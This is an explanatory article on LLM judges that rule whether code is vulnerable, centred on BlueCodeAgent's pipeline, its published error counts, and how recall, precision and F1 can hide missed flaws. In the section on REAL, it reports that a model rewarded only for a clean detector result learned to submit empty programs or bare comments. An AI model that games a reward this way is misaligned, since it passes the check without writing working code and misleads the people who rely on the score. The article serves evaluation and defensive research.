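# Why LLM judges that combine static analysis, test output and written principles can still issue false "no vulnerabilities" verdicts

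## What these judges do and what counts as a false verdict

A security judge for code is a large language model (LLM) that reads evidence about code and rules whether the code is vulnerable. Developers use such judges to sort through warnings, and AI researchers use them to grade code written by other models. The evidence can include static analysis, which examines the code without running it, as well as test output and a written list of security principles. A verdict is false if the judge reports a flaw that is not there or reports "no vulnerabilities" for code that has one. The second error is harder to notice because people usually stop looking after a "no vulnerabilities" verdict.

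### A missing check and three ways to look for it

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that someone could use to break a security rule. MITRE's *CWE-862* contains a compact example. MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness, and number 862 is missing authorization. In the example, a web page passes an employee's name to a function, which looks the employee up in a database and returns the record. A simplified version in Python looks like this:

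```python
def employee_record(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    # placeholder in the query prevents SQL injection
    query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The code guards against SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker types fragments of database commands into an input field and careless code runs them. The question mark in the query prevents this because the database treats whatever replaces it as plain data. But no line checks whether the person making the request is allowed to see the record, so anyone who can reach the page can read any employee's file. This weakness ranks fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth the year before.

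The comment in the code is an example of an assurance, a statement in the evidence that the code is safe in some respect. The comment is true, and a hurried reader could take it as a broader claim of safety, but it has no bearing on who may read the record.

Static analysis means examining code without running it. Conventional tools do this with rules. Semgrep and Bandit look for patterns in the source, such as a call that runs a shell command, while CodeQL can also trace how data travels from an input to a sensitive operation. When a rule matches, the tool issues a warning that the code may contain a particular flaw. A language model can also do static analysis by reading the code, as a judge does in its first reading.

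Conventional tools often report nothing when a vulnerability is present. Pattern rules have nothing to match when a check is missing, and *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorization among the flaws they cannot detect. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness for this flaw. Many applications have their own permission schemes, which are hard for tools to recognize, and some pages are public on purpose, so a tool that warned about every missing check would often be wrong.

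How much static analysis tools miss depends heavily on the code. Lunghi and colleagues had three language models write Python programs for SecEvalPlus, a benchmark of 140 tasks in which many of the weaknesses have no telltale pattern. Between 62 and 87 percent of the working programs failed at least one security test, and Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2 to 5.6 percent of those failures. On RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks selected to trigger the tools, they flagged 80 to 94 percent of the insecure programs. Of the working programs they flagged, an LLM judge considered 39 to 52 percent safe.

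Missing context explains many such false warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of Java test programs. The program puts two values into a lookup table, a harmless fixed text under key A and the user's input under key B. It then uses the value under key A in a system command, so the user's input never reaches the command. CodeQL and Semgrep still warn of command injection because they track that user input went into the table and that a value came out, but not which key held which value. A person reading the code can see that the warning is wrong, and a capable language model might too.

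A dynamic test runs the code in isolation on chosen inputs and records what happens. For the employee function, a developer might sign in as a personnel manager, request a record and confirm that the right one comes back. This test passes with or without the authorization check. Only a test that signs in as someone without permission would reveal that the check is missing, and to write it the developer has to know who should have permission. MITRE similarly notes that automated dynamic analysis may find every interface that doesn't require authorization, but a person must decide whether the lack of authorization violates the business's rules.

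A test that triggers a flaw is strong evidence because it shows the violation happening, but a passing test covers only the cases it ran. In their *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 98 cases from past vulnerabilities at Alibaba, with attack tests that security experts wrote and double-checked. They warn that code can pass these tests and still be open to attack through inputs the tests never exercised.

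A judge's constitution is a list of written security principles in its prompt. One principle might be that any function returning personal data must check that the requester is allowed to see it. This would direct a judge to the missing check in the employee function, but the principle contains no information about the code under review. The judge still has to notice that the function lacks the check and that no other part of the application performs it. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and no human labels of harmful answers. Designers of code judges later adopted the word for principles that a model reads while judging.

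### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A clean verdict means the judge found no vulnerabilities. Testers of security tools call a reported flaw a "positive" and a clean verdict a "negative", then check whether each is true or false. The invented numbers below describe a judge that examined 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them vulnerable.

| | Judge reports a vulnerability | Judge gives a clean verdict | Total |
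|---|---|---|---|
| Code is vulnerable | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives (false clean verdicts) | 100 |
| Code is safe | 120 false positives (false alarms) | 780 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five measures can be calculated from the table. The definitions of recall, precision and F1 come from the *SATE VI Report* (2023) by Delaitre, Black and colleagues, which describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluation of static analysis tools.

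- Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the judge reports: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of vulnerable code that receives a clean verdict: 20 / 100 = 20%. It always equals 100% minus recall.
- Precision is the share of the judge's reports that are correct: 80 / 200 = 40%.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to about 53% here.
- The false share of clean verdicts is the share of clean verdicts that went to vulnerable code: 20 / 800 = 2.5%.

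The miss rate is easy to confuse with the false share of clean verdicts, but in this example it is eight times as large. The miss rate tells a reader what share of flaws get through, while the false share helps someone decide whether to trust a clean verdict and depends on how common vulnerable code is. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, examines another 1,000 pieces, half of them vulnerable. It still misses 20 percent of the vulnerable pieces, or 100, and correctly clears about 433 safe ones. Although the judge has not changed, the false share rises from 2.5 to about 19 percent, and precision rises from 40 to about 86 percent.

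Delaitre and colleagues caution that synthetic test suites contain one sound case for every flawed one, while in practice flawed places are much rarer than sound ones. Published figures for precision and the false share on such a suite therefore don't apply to a working codebase without adjustment.

F1 has a different drawback in that it can hide missed vulnerabilities. A second judge with a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 40 percent would have the same F1 as the judge in the table, yet it would miss 60 of the 100 vulnerable pieces instead of 20. For this reason, Delaitre and colleagues prefer to keep precision and recall separate. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems, including an older trained classifier named LineVul, on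 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent. LineVul dismissed every warning as a false alarm. Since 328 of them were false alarms, its accuracy was 76 percent, even though it recognized none of the 105 real bugs.

All these measures require knowing which code is vulnerable, and often nobody does. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 182 papers that merely counted the vulnerabilities a tool had detected and only 39 that reported recall. The survey links this to a lack of test data in which the vulnerabilities are already known, which is needed to count how many a tool missed.

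Experts can also disagree about whether a program is secure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label the same 50 programs as secure or not, and the engineers agreed on 33. One considered 30 of the programs secure and the other only 17. A verdict is therefore false relative to some reference, whether a successful attack, a failed security test or an expert's label, and the choice of reference can change the error rates considerably.

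### Why designers add a judge

The main reason is false alarms. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on the use of conventional static analysis tools, and more than two-thirds of them reported false alarms as a recurring problem. Little more than half as many reported the next most frequent complaint, poorly presented output. In Du and colleagues' final dataset of warnings at Tencent, 76 percent were false, and they put the share above 90 percent when they included records they had excluded for lack of context. The company's tool is designed to favor recall over precision. Reviewers needed about 10 minutes to inspect a warning, and up to 20 when it went through two rounds.

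Besides wasting time, too many false alarms can lead developers to miss real vulnerabilities. Developers who keep meeting false alarms inspect the output less carefully, and *QASecClaw* (2026), which presents an LLM system for filtering warnings, points out that real vulnerabilities can then go unnoticed among the incorrect reports. Some developers silence the warnings altogether. Xiong and Zhang cite evidence that 50.8 percent of the instructions developers write to suppress a warning no longer suppress anything, yet may hide a legitimate warning later. The risk of missed flaws makes the case for a filter stronger than saved labor alone would. On the OWASP Benchmark, the *QASecClaw* system cut false alarms from 560 to 64.

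A judge can consider context that the tool's rules leave out, and it can weigh a warning against test results. A decision that the warning is a false alarm is a dismissal. Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent* combines static analysis, test output and a constitution of written principles in its final judgment. The constitution is meant to catch more flaws, and the dynamic tests are meant to remove false alarms. To reduce false alarms, a judge must be able to withdraw warnings, so it may withdraw a correct one.

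### What the two errors cost, and where the verdicts go

A false alarm wastes review time, but the reviewer usually discovers the mistake on reading the code. A false clean verdict ends the review, because the developer receives the same message as for safe code and has no particular reason to look again. Such a verdict can occur when no warning was raised, as with a pattern-matching tool and the employee function, or when the judge dismissed a correct warning.

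Du and colleagues describe a review procedure at Tencent that takes account of this difference. Developers inspect every warning, and a different reviewer checks any decision that a warning is false. Warnings that the reviewers cannot settle stay open for more senior colleagues. This is an escalation, which means keeping a warning open and passing it to a person or a stronger check. Practitioners elsewhere have expressed the worry about missed flaws more bluntly, and *False negative -- that one is going to kill you* (Ami, Moran and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from one of them.

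Judges' verdicts have three main uses, and a false clean verdict does different harm in each.

In code review, a judge's verdict helps decide which warnings a person will see, so a wrong dismissal can let the flaw into the finished product. Du and colleagues tested four LLMs in this role on Tencent's warnings.

Benchmarks use verdicts to score models. Chen and colleagues rely on tests for most vulnerabilities, but for those that tests assess poorly, such as weak cryptography or passwords written into the code, they take a majority vote among an odd number of LLM judges. If the majority misses a flaw, the model under evaluation gets credit for insecure code, which inflates the score that people may use to choose a coding assistant.

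When a judge is used in training, its verdict becomes a reward. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give a code-writing model 2 points when a second model judges its code secure and 0 otherwise, plus smaller rewards for preserving what the code does. A false "no vulnerabilities" verdict therefore gives flawed code the full 2 points, and training makes the model more likely to write such code again.

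## How the judge reaches its verdict, step by step

BlueCodeAgent can use all three kinds of evidence only if its first reading of the code raises a warning. Microsoft Research developed it with the University of Chicago, two other American universities and the company VirtueAI, and the team presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The system also screens requests for biased or malicious code, but it runs tests only when checking code for vulnerabilities. The team sets out the vulnerability check as Algorithm 1. In the outline below, T is the code under review and C is the constitution.

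```text
S = a model's reading of T, guided by C
if S reports no vulnerability:
    return S                  # the review ends here
D = a test program that a model writes in response to S
E = the output of D, run in a sandbox
return a model's final judgment, based on S, T, E and C
```

### Writing the constitution

BlueCodeAgent writes a new set of principles, called a constitution, for each piece of code, starting from a store of examples. For vulnerable code, the store holds pairs of programs that GPT-4o wrote, one insecure and one secure. Each pair illustrates a known type of weakness.

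An embedding model turns the code under review and each example in the store into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The system picks the three examples closest to the code, and GPT-4o summarizes them into principles in two parts, one describing what safe code does and the other what unsafe code does. In the paper's notation, the principles are C = M(Top-k(x, K)), where x is the code, K the store, k = 3 and M the summarizing model.

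The quality of the principles depends on what is in the store. The main experiments tested how the system handles unfamiliar flaws, so the store covered 13 CWE types and the test programs covered 14 others. Missing authorization was one of those 14. When BlueCodeAgent reviewed code for it, its three examples illustrated other weaknesses, and the principles could help only where they also applied to missing authorization.

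### A first reading that can end the review

Next, a language model reads the code together with the constitution and reports whether it finds a vulnerability. Algorithm 1 calls this component the "StaticAnalyzer", but unlike tools such as Semgrep or CodeQL, it applies no fixed rules and doesn't trace data flow. That lets it detect a missing check, but it may also overlook a flaw that a pattern rule would catch every time.

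If the model reads the code and reports no vulnerability, the algorithm returns that as the final verdict without writing a test, running anything in the sandbox, or making a second call to check the code. A "no vulnerabilities" verdict from BlueCodeAgent can therefore be based on test results or on one model's reading alone, and users can tell which only from the accompanying explanation.

Exiting early when code has no warning makes sense because the tests are there to remove false alarms. The team added the tests after finding that examples or a constitution made models even more likely to flag safe code.

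### Tests and the final judgment

When the first reading contains a warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans test cases and writes a program that includes a copy of the code under review. The system runs this program in a Docker container, an isolated environment that limits the harm faulty code can do, and captures what it prints. In a final call, a model uses the evidence to give the verdict.

| Step | Who or what does it | Result |
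|---|---|---|
| Find similar examples | text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model | Three examples |
| Write the constitution | GPT-4o | Safe and unsafe principles |
| First reading | GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the version | A warning, or a clean verdict that ends the review |
| Write the tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A test program |
| Run the tests | Docker container, no model | Printed output |
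| Final judgment | A model the paper does not name separately, presumably the one that did the first reading | Verdict and explanation |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model would probably read the code better, but using one would not change the order of the steps or the point at which the review can stop.

Algorithm 1 has no rule for what the final call should do when the evidence conflicts. If the first reading describes a flaw but the tests pass, the algorithm doesn't require the model to check whether the tests exercised that flaw, and it assigns no weights to the two kinds of evidence. It also has no separate branch for a test program that crashes, so the final call would receive the error message as ordinary text. The verdict must be safe or unsafe, so there is no way to escalate a warning that the evidence neither confirms nor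 rules out.

This design limits what testing can achieve. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable code that the first reading flags, and *b* the share of those warnings that the final call keeps. Then

recall = *a* × *b*, and miss rate = 1 − *a* × *b*.

If, for illustration, the first reading flags 90 percent of vulnerable programs (*a*) and testing leaves 95 percent of those warnings in place (*b*), recall is 85.5 percent. The other 14.5 percent of vulnerable programs get a clean verdict, 10 points from the early exit and 4.5 from withdrawn warnings. Because *b* cannot exceed 1, testing cannot raise recall above that of the first reading. On safe code, the same multiplication reduces false alarms, because every warning withdrawn there was false. In the team's published error counts, adding tests to the constitution reduced false alarms but also lost a few correct warnings.

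The judge can also miss a flaw when the first reading flags the right code for the wrong reason. The model that writes the tests works from that warning. If the warning describes an injection flaw but the real problem is a missing permission check, the injection tests may correctly pass, and the final call may then clear the program even though no test checked permissions.

### A warning withdrawn: see_user_profile

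The paper's appendix follows one program through the whole procedure. It is a close relative of the employee function, except that this one does check who is asking. Here it is in condensed form, with shortened names:

```python
def see_user_profile(requester, target):
    try:
        if requester == target or USERS[requester]["role"] == "admin":
            return PROFILES[target]
        return "Unauthorized"
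    except KeyError:      # the ID or the role does not exist
        return "Profile not found"
```

The accompanying data contains four users, and only User 1 is an administrator. Users may see their own profile, administrators may see any profile, and any other request returns "Unauthorized".

The program's "safe" label comes from the benchmark that supplied it. For the Python part of *SeCodePLT* (2024), researchers wrote a vulnerable and a patched version of each original program by hand, along with security tests. A language model then produced variants by changing names and reordering instructions. The researchers kept a variant only if both versions performed the intended task, the patched version passed every security test and the vulnerable version failed. So the label also rests on tests, but ones that a vulnerable version of the same program had failed.

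Without a constitution, the base model wrongly reported missing authorization (CWE-862). BlueCodeAgent then produced a constitution that fits the case well, even though the store had no examples of this weakness. Its safe principles are to check the user's role before granting access, to confirm that the user exists before doing anything with user data, and to let non-administrators see only their own data. Its unsafe principles describe code that omits such checks.

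The model read the program again with these principles and gave the same warning. Its explanation acknowledges that the main access rules are correct but raises two objections: a future change could open a loophole, and the "Profile not found" message does not distinguish authenticated users from others. These objections hardly support the warning, since neither describes a way for someone to see a profile they shouldn't.

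Because there was a warning, the procedure moved on to testing. Claude wrote six tests:

| Test | Who asks | Whose profile | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's access | User 1 (administrator) | User 2 | The profile |
| Own profile | User 2 | User 2 | The profile |
| Another user's profile | User 2 | User 3 | "Unauthorized" |
| Unknown requester | ID 999 | User 1 | "Profile not found" |
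| Unknown profile | User 1 (administrator) | ID 999 | "Profile not found" |
| Missing role | User 5, added with no role | User 1 | "Profile not found" |

If someone deleted only the authorization check, three of the six tests would fail, while those for an administrator's access, a user's own profile and an unknown profile would still pass. The tests could therefore detect the simplest form of missing authorization, so their passing is a fair reason to doubt the warning.

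Claude said the last test would use "role manipulation" to see whether authorization could be bypassed, but the program only adds a user with no role. It never changes anyone's role or tries any role besides administrator and ordinary user.

All six tests passed, and the program printed "security test cases all passed, no vulnerabilities found." Claude had written that sentence into the program before any test ran, to print if all six results matched. The program did not print the results themselves, so the execution output given to the final call was an assurance worded like a verdict, and it went beyond what the six calls had established.

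The final judge withdrew the warning and reported no vulnerabilities. Its stated reasons were that administrators can see any profile, ordinary users can see only their own, and the function correctly handles unknown IDs and copes with missing roles. It also described the testing as comprehensive and the code as adhering to the safe principles. The reference to missing roles suggests that the judge saw the test program as well as its output, since neither the first reading nor the printed sentence mentions them. Microsoft Research also lists the generated test code among the inputs to the final judgment.

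Withdrawing the warning was correct. But the team chose this case to illustrate how testing removes a false alarm, so it is not evidence of how often withdrawals are correct.

### The same explanation over a real flaw

A small invented change shows how much of the judge's explanation depends on the code being safe. Suppose user 4 is a guest, with the role "guest", and the programmer has written the access condition slightly differently:

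```python
if requester == target or USERS[requester]["role"] != "user":
```

The programmer wanted to let administrators through, but this line lets through anyone whose role is not "user", so the guest can now read every profile. All six tests still pass because none of them makes a request as the guest, and the test program prints the same sentence as before.

The judge's four observations would remain true of the flawed version: administrators can see any profile, users with the ordinary role see only their own, and the function handles unknown IDs and missing roles correctly. These observations restate test results, so they would be the same for any code that produced the same results. The judge could also repeat that the testing was comprehensive and that the code is secure in real-world use, but both statements would be false for the flawed version.

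The appeal to the constitution should lead to a different result, because one of the safe principles is that non-administrators may see only their own data. To detect the violation, the judge would have to compare this principle with the access condition, which it could do because it has the code. But the judge never discusses that condition in its published explanation and supports its conclusion with test results. The best argument for the function's safety, that the condition admits only the profile's owner and administrators, appears instead in the first reading, as a concession within the mistaken warning.

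The claim about the constitution is overstated even for the original program. Another safe principle is to confirm that a user exists before using their data, but when people request their own profile, the function returns it without checking the list of users. If an administrator deleted a user's account but left the profile in place, a request with the old ID would still return the profile. Nothing leaks with the published data because every profile in it belongs to an existing user. But none of the six tests covers a profile left behind by a deleted account, and the judge's output does not mention this case.

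Researchers have begun to check reasoning separately from verdicts. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) presents VERA, an eight-stage audit of a model's written reasoning about a vulnerability. One stage checks whether the explanation agrees with the model's step-by-step account of the program and whether the verdict follows from the weaknesses the model claims to have found. A model can give the right verdict and still be rated as having major errors, for example when its reasoning is fabricated. The judge in the see_user_profile case did not invent any test results, but its six correct results were weak grounds for concluding that the whole function was secure.

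### Other ways to merge the evidence

Other public systems combine similar evidence under stricter rules. One of them, REAL, trains models to write code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, give each generated program a reward that combines two numbers:

*r* = α × *r*(quality) + (1 − α) × *r*(function)

For security tasks, *r*(quality) is 1 if a detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The detector is a conventional program that, for most weaknesses, traces whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation. *r*(function) is the share of unit tests the code passes, and these tests check whether the code works, not whether it is secure. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the paper's overview describes a plain average (α = ½). Code that fails to run gets −1.

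With equal weights, a program that passes every unit test but triggers the detector earns 0.5, and one that triggers nothing and passes 60 percent of its tests earns 0.8. Passing the tests never cancels a warning in this scheme, whereas in BlueCodeAgent it can lead the judge to withdraw one. A false alarm therefore always lowers the score by half a point. If the detector misses a flaw, a program that passes all its unit tests earns 1.0, the same as a safe one.

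Yao and colleagues also trained models with each number alone as the reward. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for passing unit tests, the share of its database programs in which the detector found no vulnerabilities fell from 88 to 6 percent, while the share passing all unit tests rose from 65 to 87 percent. When they rewarded only a clean result from the detector, the model learned in early experiments to submit empty programs or just comments, which contain nothing to flag. With the combined reward, the detector found no vulnerabilities in any of the database programs, and 86 percent passed their unit tests. The security figures come from the same detector that supplied the reward, so they leave out any flaws it can't detect.

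The BlueCodeAgent team compared its system with a simpler way of merging opinions, described by Microsoft Research. Three language models judged the code independently, then read one another's opinions and could revise their own. The team took a majority vote both before and after the discussion. Voting follows a fixed rule, but it counts opinions regardless of the evidence behind them.

Some newer systems distinguish a failed attempt to exploit a weakness from a finding that the code is safe. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs, most of them written to be risky or vulnerable, and had a language model read the 654 that neither tool flagged. The model reported 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 of these files. A second agent, built on the same model, then tried to exploit each weakness and classified the result as confirmed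 (120), partially confirmed (20), not triggered (208) or inconclusive (46). "Not triggered" means that the attempts produced no evidence of exploitation, and the researchers stress that the weakness may still be real.

Six of the confirmed weaknesses were cases of missing authorization, a weakness that neither conventional tool had reported anywhere in the collection. But the design has the same gap as BlueCodeAgent's early exit, because files the model does not flag never reach the exploit stage. The other 419 files were left out this way, so Pourleyli and colleagues do not treat their results as an estimate of how many files are exploitable. They also warn that using one model for both agents may lead the second to confirm the first one's mistakes.

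OpenAnt, an open-source system for finding vulnerabilities in whole projects, checks some code again even after a model has rated it safe. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) explain that one model call rates a function on a five-step scale from "vulnerable" to "safe". Whatever the rating, another call then takes the role of a remote attacker and must try several approaches before it may conclude that there is no vulnerability. But OpenAnt can also stop reviewing a function before it reaches these two calls. Across eight projects, a model at an earlier stage examined 2,281 functions that outside input could reach and passed on only the 586 it considered exploitable.

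The attacker stage left 190 candidates for testing, and generated exploits reproduced 144 of them. OpenAnt recorded the other 46 as inconclusive (24), not reproduced (13), errors in the test setup (8) or blocked (1). Korda and Evron still consider these plausible vulnerabilities that the automatically built test environments could not reproduce.

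## How many "no vulnerabilities" verdicts are false

In the BlueCodeAgent team's own test, 19 percent of the system's "no vulnerabilities" verdicts were false when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28 percent when it ran on GPT-4o. Half the code in that test was vulnerable, so both figures would be much lower on ordinary code. The team published the counts needed to calculate these percentages, but not the percentages themselves.

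### The published counts

The test set consists of 280 short pieces of code from SeCodePLT, 140 of them vulnerable and 140 repaired. Microsoft Research and its partners ran both models in five settings:

- **Direct prompting:** the model reads the code without extra help.
- **Tests only:** the model reads the code without a constitution, and any warning leads to tests and a final judgment.
- **Examples only:** the model sees the most similar programs from the store, instead of principles summarized from them, and nobody runs tests.
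- **Constitution only:** the model reads the code with the written principles, again without tests.
- **Constitution and tests:** this is the full system.

The team reported the first three columns of numbers below and the F1 scores. The miss rate and the false share of clean verdicts are calculated from those figures.

| Model and setting | Missed vulnerabilities | False alarms | Correct clean verdicts | Miss rate | False share of clean verdicts | F1 |
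|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 19 | 116 | 24 | 13.6% | 44.2% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, tests only | 28 | 97 | 43 | 20.0% | 39.4% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 10 | 129 | 11 | 7.1% | 47.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, constitution only | 11 | 120 | 20 | 7.9% | 35.5% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, constitution and tests | 12 | 109 | 31 | 8.6% | 27.9% | 0.68 |
| Claude, direct prompting | 24 | 54 | 86 | 17.1% | 21.8% | 0.75 |
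| Claude, tests only | 29 | 42 | 98 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 0.76 |
| Claude, examples only | 23 | 44 | 96 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 0.78 |
| Claude, constitution only | 17 | 62 | 78 | 12.1% | 17.9% | 0.76 |
| Claude, constitution and tests | 21 | 50 | 90 | 15.0% | 18.9% | 0.77 |

In the full system, GPT-4o missed fewer vulnerabilities than Claude, but mainly because it flagged 237 of the 280 snippets, including 78 percent of the repaired ones. More than a quarter of its few "no vulnerabilities" verdicts were false.

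A judge that understands a flaw should flag the vulnerable version of a program and clear the repaired one. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 87 influential works on machine learning for vulnerability detection, recommends reporting how often a system gets both right. The BlueCodeAgent counts are totals rather than results for each pair, but they limit how many pairs can be correct. The full system on GPT-4o cleared only 31 repaired snippets, so it can have judged at most 31 of the 140 pairs correctly, or 22 percent. With Claude, it must have judged between 69 and 90 pairs correctly.

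### What adding tests changed

Adding tests to the constitution reduced Claude's false alarms from 62 to 50 and raised its misses from 17 to 21. GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 120 to 109, while its misses rose from 11 to 12.

With testing, the share of clean verdicts that were false rose from 17.9 to 18.9 percent for Claude and fell from a very poor 35.5 percent to 27.9 percent for GPT-4o. Testing produced 16 additional clean verdicts from Claude, and 4 of them (25 percent) were false, a higher share than before. GPT-4o gained 12 clean verdicts, of which only 1 was false.

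These are net changes. The review ends if the first reading finds no vulnerability, so testing can only withdraw warnings, not add them. If both settings started from the same first readings, the Claude version withdrew exactly 16 warnings after testing, 4 of them correct, and its other 17 misses came from the first reading. For GPT-4o, 11 of the 12 misses would come from the first reading. But if the model reread the code in each setting, its readings may have varied by chance, and testing could have removed more or fewer correct warnings than these counts suggest.

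The sample is also small. A miss rate of 15 percent measured on 140 snippets is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10 to 22 percent, so Claude's four extra misses are weak evidence on their own. Misses rose in all four comparisons, for both models and with or without a constitution, which strengthens the evidence because the design would lead one to expect that pattern.

The full system made fewer errors of both kinds than direct prompting. Claude's misses fell from 24 to 21 and its false alarms from 54 to 50, and GPT-4o also improved on both. This supports Microsoft Research's claim in its blog post that constitutions and tests together make the system "both more accurate and more reliable". The post credits testing with removing false alarms but does not mention that it also removes some correct warnings. The constitution accounts for the whole reduction in misses, and testing reverses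 part of it.

Claude also did well in a simpler setup, where it saw example programs and ran no tests. It raised 44 false alarms and missed 23 vulnerabilities, which is six fewer false alarms and two more misses than the full system. Its F1 of 0.78 is the highest in the table. GPT-4o's false alarms, by contrast, rose from 116 to 129 with examples.

### Where the 19.3 percent comes from

According to the introduction to the ICML version of the paper, dynamic testing reduced false alarms by an average of 19.3 percent compared with direct prompting. This average matches the setting with tests but no constitution, where GPT-4o's false alarms fell from 116 to 97 (16.4 percent) and Claude's fell from 54 to 42 (22.2 percent). With the full system, the reductions were 6.0 and 7.4 percent, an average of 6.7.

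In the setting that produced the 19.3 percent, misses rose from 19 to 28 for GPT-4o and from 24 to 29 for Claude, an increase of 34 percent when averaged in the same way. Together, the two models raised 31 fewer false alarms but also 14 fewer correct warnings. Both ended up missing about a fifth of the vulnerable snippets, the highest miss rates in the table.

Microsoft Research and its partners say this setting has limited benefit because the base model often fails to identify vulnerabilities without a constitution. That explains the 19 vulnerabilities GPT-4o missed under direct prompting, but not the 9 more it missed when given test results.

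The constitution may also help the final judge keep correct warnings. Testing led GPT-4o to drop nine correct warnings without a constitution but only one with it. Claude dropped five without it and four with it, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Why F1 hides the extra misses

Claude's F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.77 when the team added tests to the constitution, although its misses rose from 17 to 21. To see why, it helps to write F1 in terms of counts, where TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms and V the number of vulnerable snippets:

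F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + V)

Suppose testing withdraws *x* correct warnings and *y* false ones. The top of the fraction shrinks by the proportion *x* / TP, and the bottom by (*x* + *y*) / (TP + FP + V). F1 rises if the bottom shrinks by the larger proportion, which works out to

*y* / *x* > 2 / F1 − 1.

For Claude with a constitution, the right-hand side is about 1.6, so F1 improves whenever testing removes more than 1.6 false alarms for each correct warning it loses. Testing actually removed 12 false alarms and lost four correct warnings, a ratio of 3. If it had lost seven correct warnings instead, F1 would still have gone up slightly. Tencent's reviewers needed 10 minutes per warning, so this exchange rate equates a missed vulnerability with about 16 minutes of work, which is very little for a security flaw.

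A judge that flags every snippet as vulnerable also gets a high F1 score. Flagging all 280 snippets would produce 140 correct warnings and 140 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o scored below that under direct prompting, and the full system raised it only to 0.68. *Featherweight Assisted Vulnerability Discovery* (2022) treats flagging everything as the minimum a more sophisticated predictor must beat. The ICML version of the BlueCodeAgent paper also reports an F1 of 0.73 for GPT-4o on 32 unsafe and 25 safe programs from another benchmark, CWEval. Flagging all of those programs would score 0.72.

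The team reports only F1 for the rival systems. PurpCode, a model trained for secure coding, scored 0.67. On a test set that is half vulnerable, that score is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 50 percent. A judge would score 0.67 if it flagged everything, or if it found only half the vulnerabilities but raised no false alarms.

The F1 score expected from random guessing depends on how common vulnerable code is. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), random guessing scored about 4 percent on a benchmark with few vulnerable functions, and the best model scored 20.69 percent. That result reflects more skill than an F1 of 67 percent on the BlueCodeAgent test set.

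One remedy is to give recall more weight. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability scanners, argues that F1 wrongly treats a missed vulnerability and a false alarm as equally serious. For production and high-risk software it prefers F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Adding tests lowered Claude's F3 from 0.85 to 0.83. But flagging every snippet would score 0.91, higher than any setting in the table, so F3 is no better than F1 as the sole measure on this test set.

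No single weighting of missed flaws against false alarms suits every project. Ristea and colleagues point out that how much a missed flaw matters depends on the software and on when the check takes place, and that the works they surveyed disagree about which error is worse. One used a score that favors recall, and another used one that favors precision. Ristea and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of right and wrong verdicts, along with recall at several stated false alarm rates. The BlueCodeAgent team published its counts, which is how readers can see the extra misses.

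The choice of measure has reversed conclusions before. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes a model that looked promising by accuracy and F1. But with false alarms held to a low limit, the model missed 81.77 percent of vulnerable functions, and the researchers concluded that it was useless in practice.

### The same judge where vulnerable code is rare

Vulnerable code is much rarer in most large collections than in the BlueCodeAgent test. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that 4.5 percent of the functions in BigVul and 5.4 percent of those in DiverseVul, two widely used datasets, are vulnerable. The following example applies Claude's measured error rates to 1,000 snippets, 50 of them vulnerable.

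| | Constitution only | Constitution and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable snippets missed | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Correct clean verdicts | 529 | 611 |
| False share of clean verdicts | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Correct warnings | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| False alarms | 421 | 339 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The full system misses 7 or 8 of the 50 vulnerabilities, and about 1.2 percent of its clean verdicts are false. That rate is low enough for a developer to reasonably trust any single clean verdict, but a security team responsible for all 1,000 snippets would still have 15 percent of the vulnerabilities left to find. The rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because clearing every snippet without looking would be wrong only 5 percent of the time.

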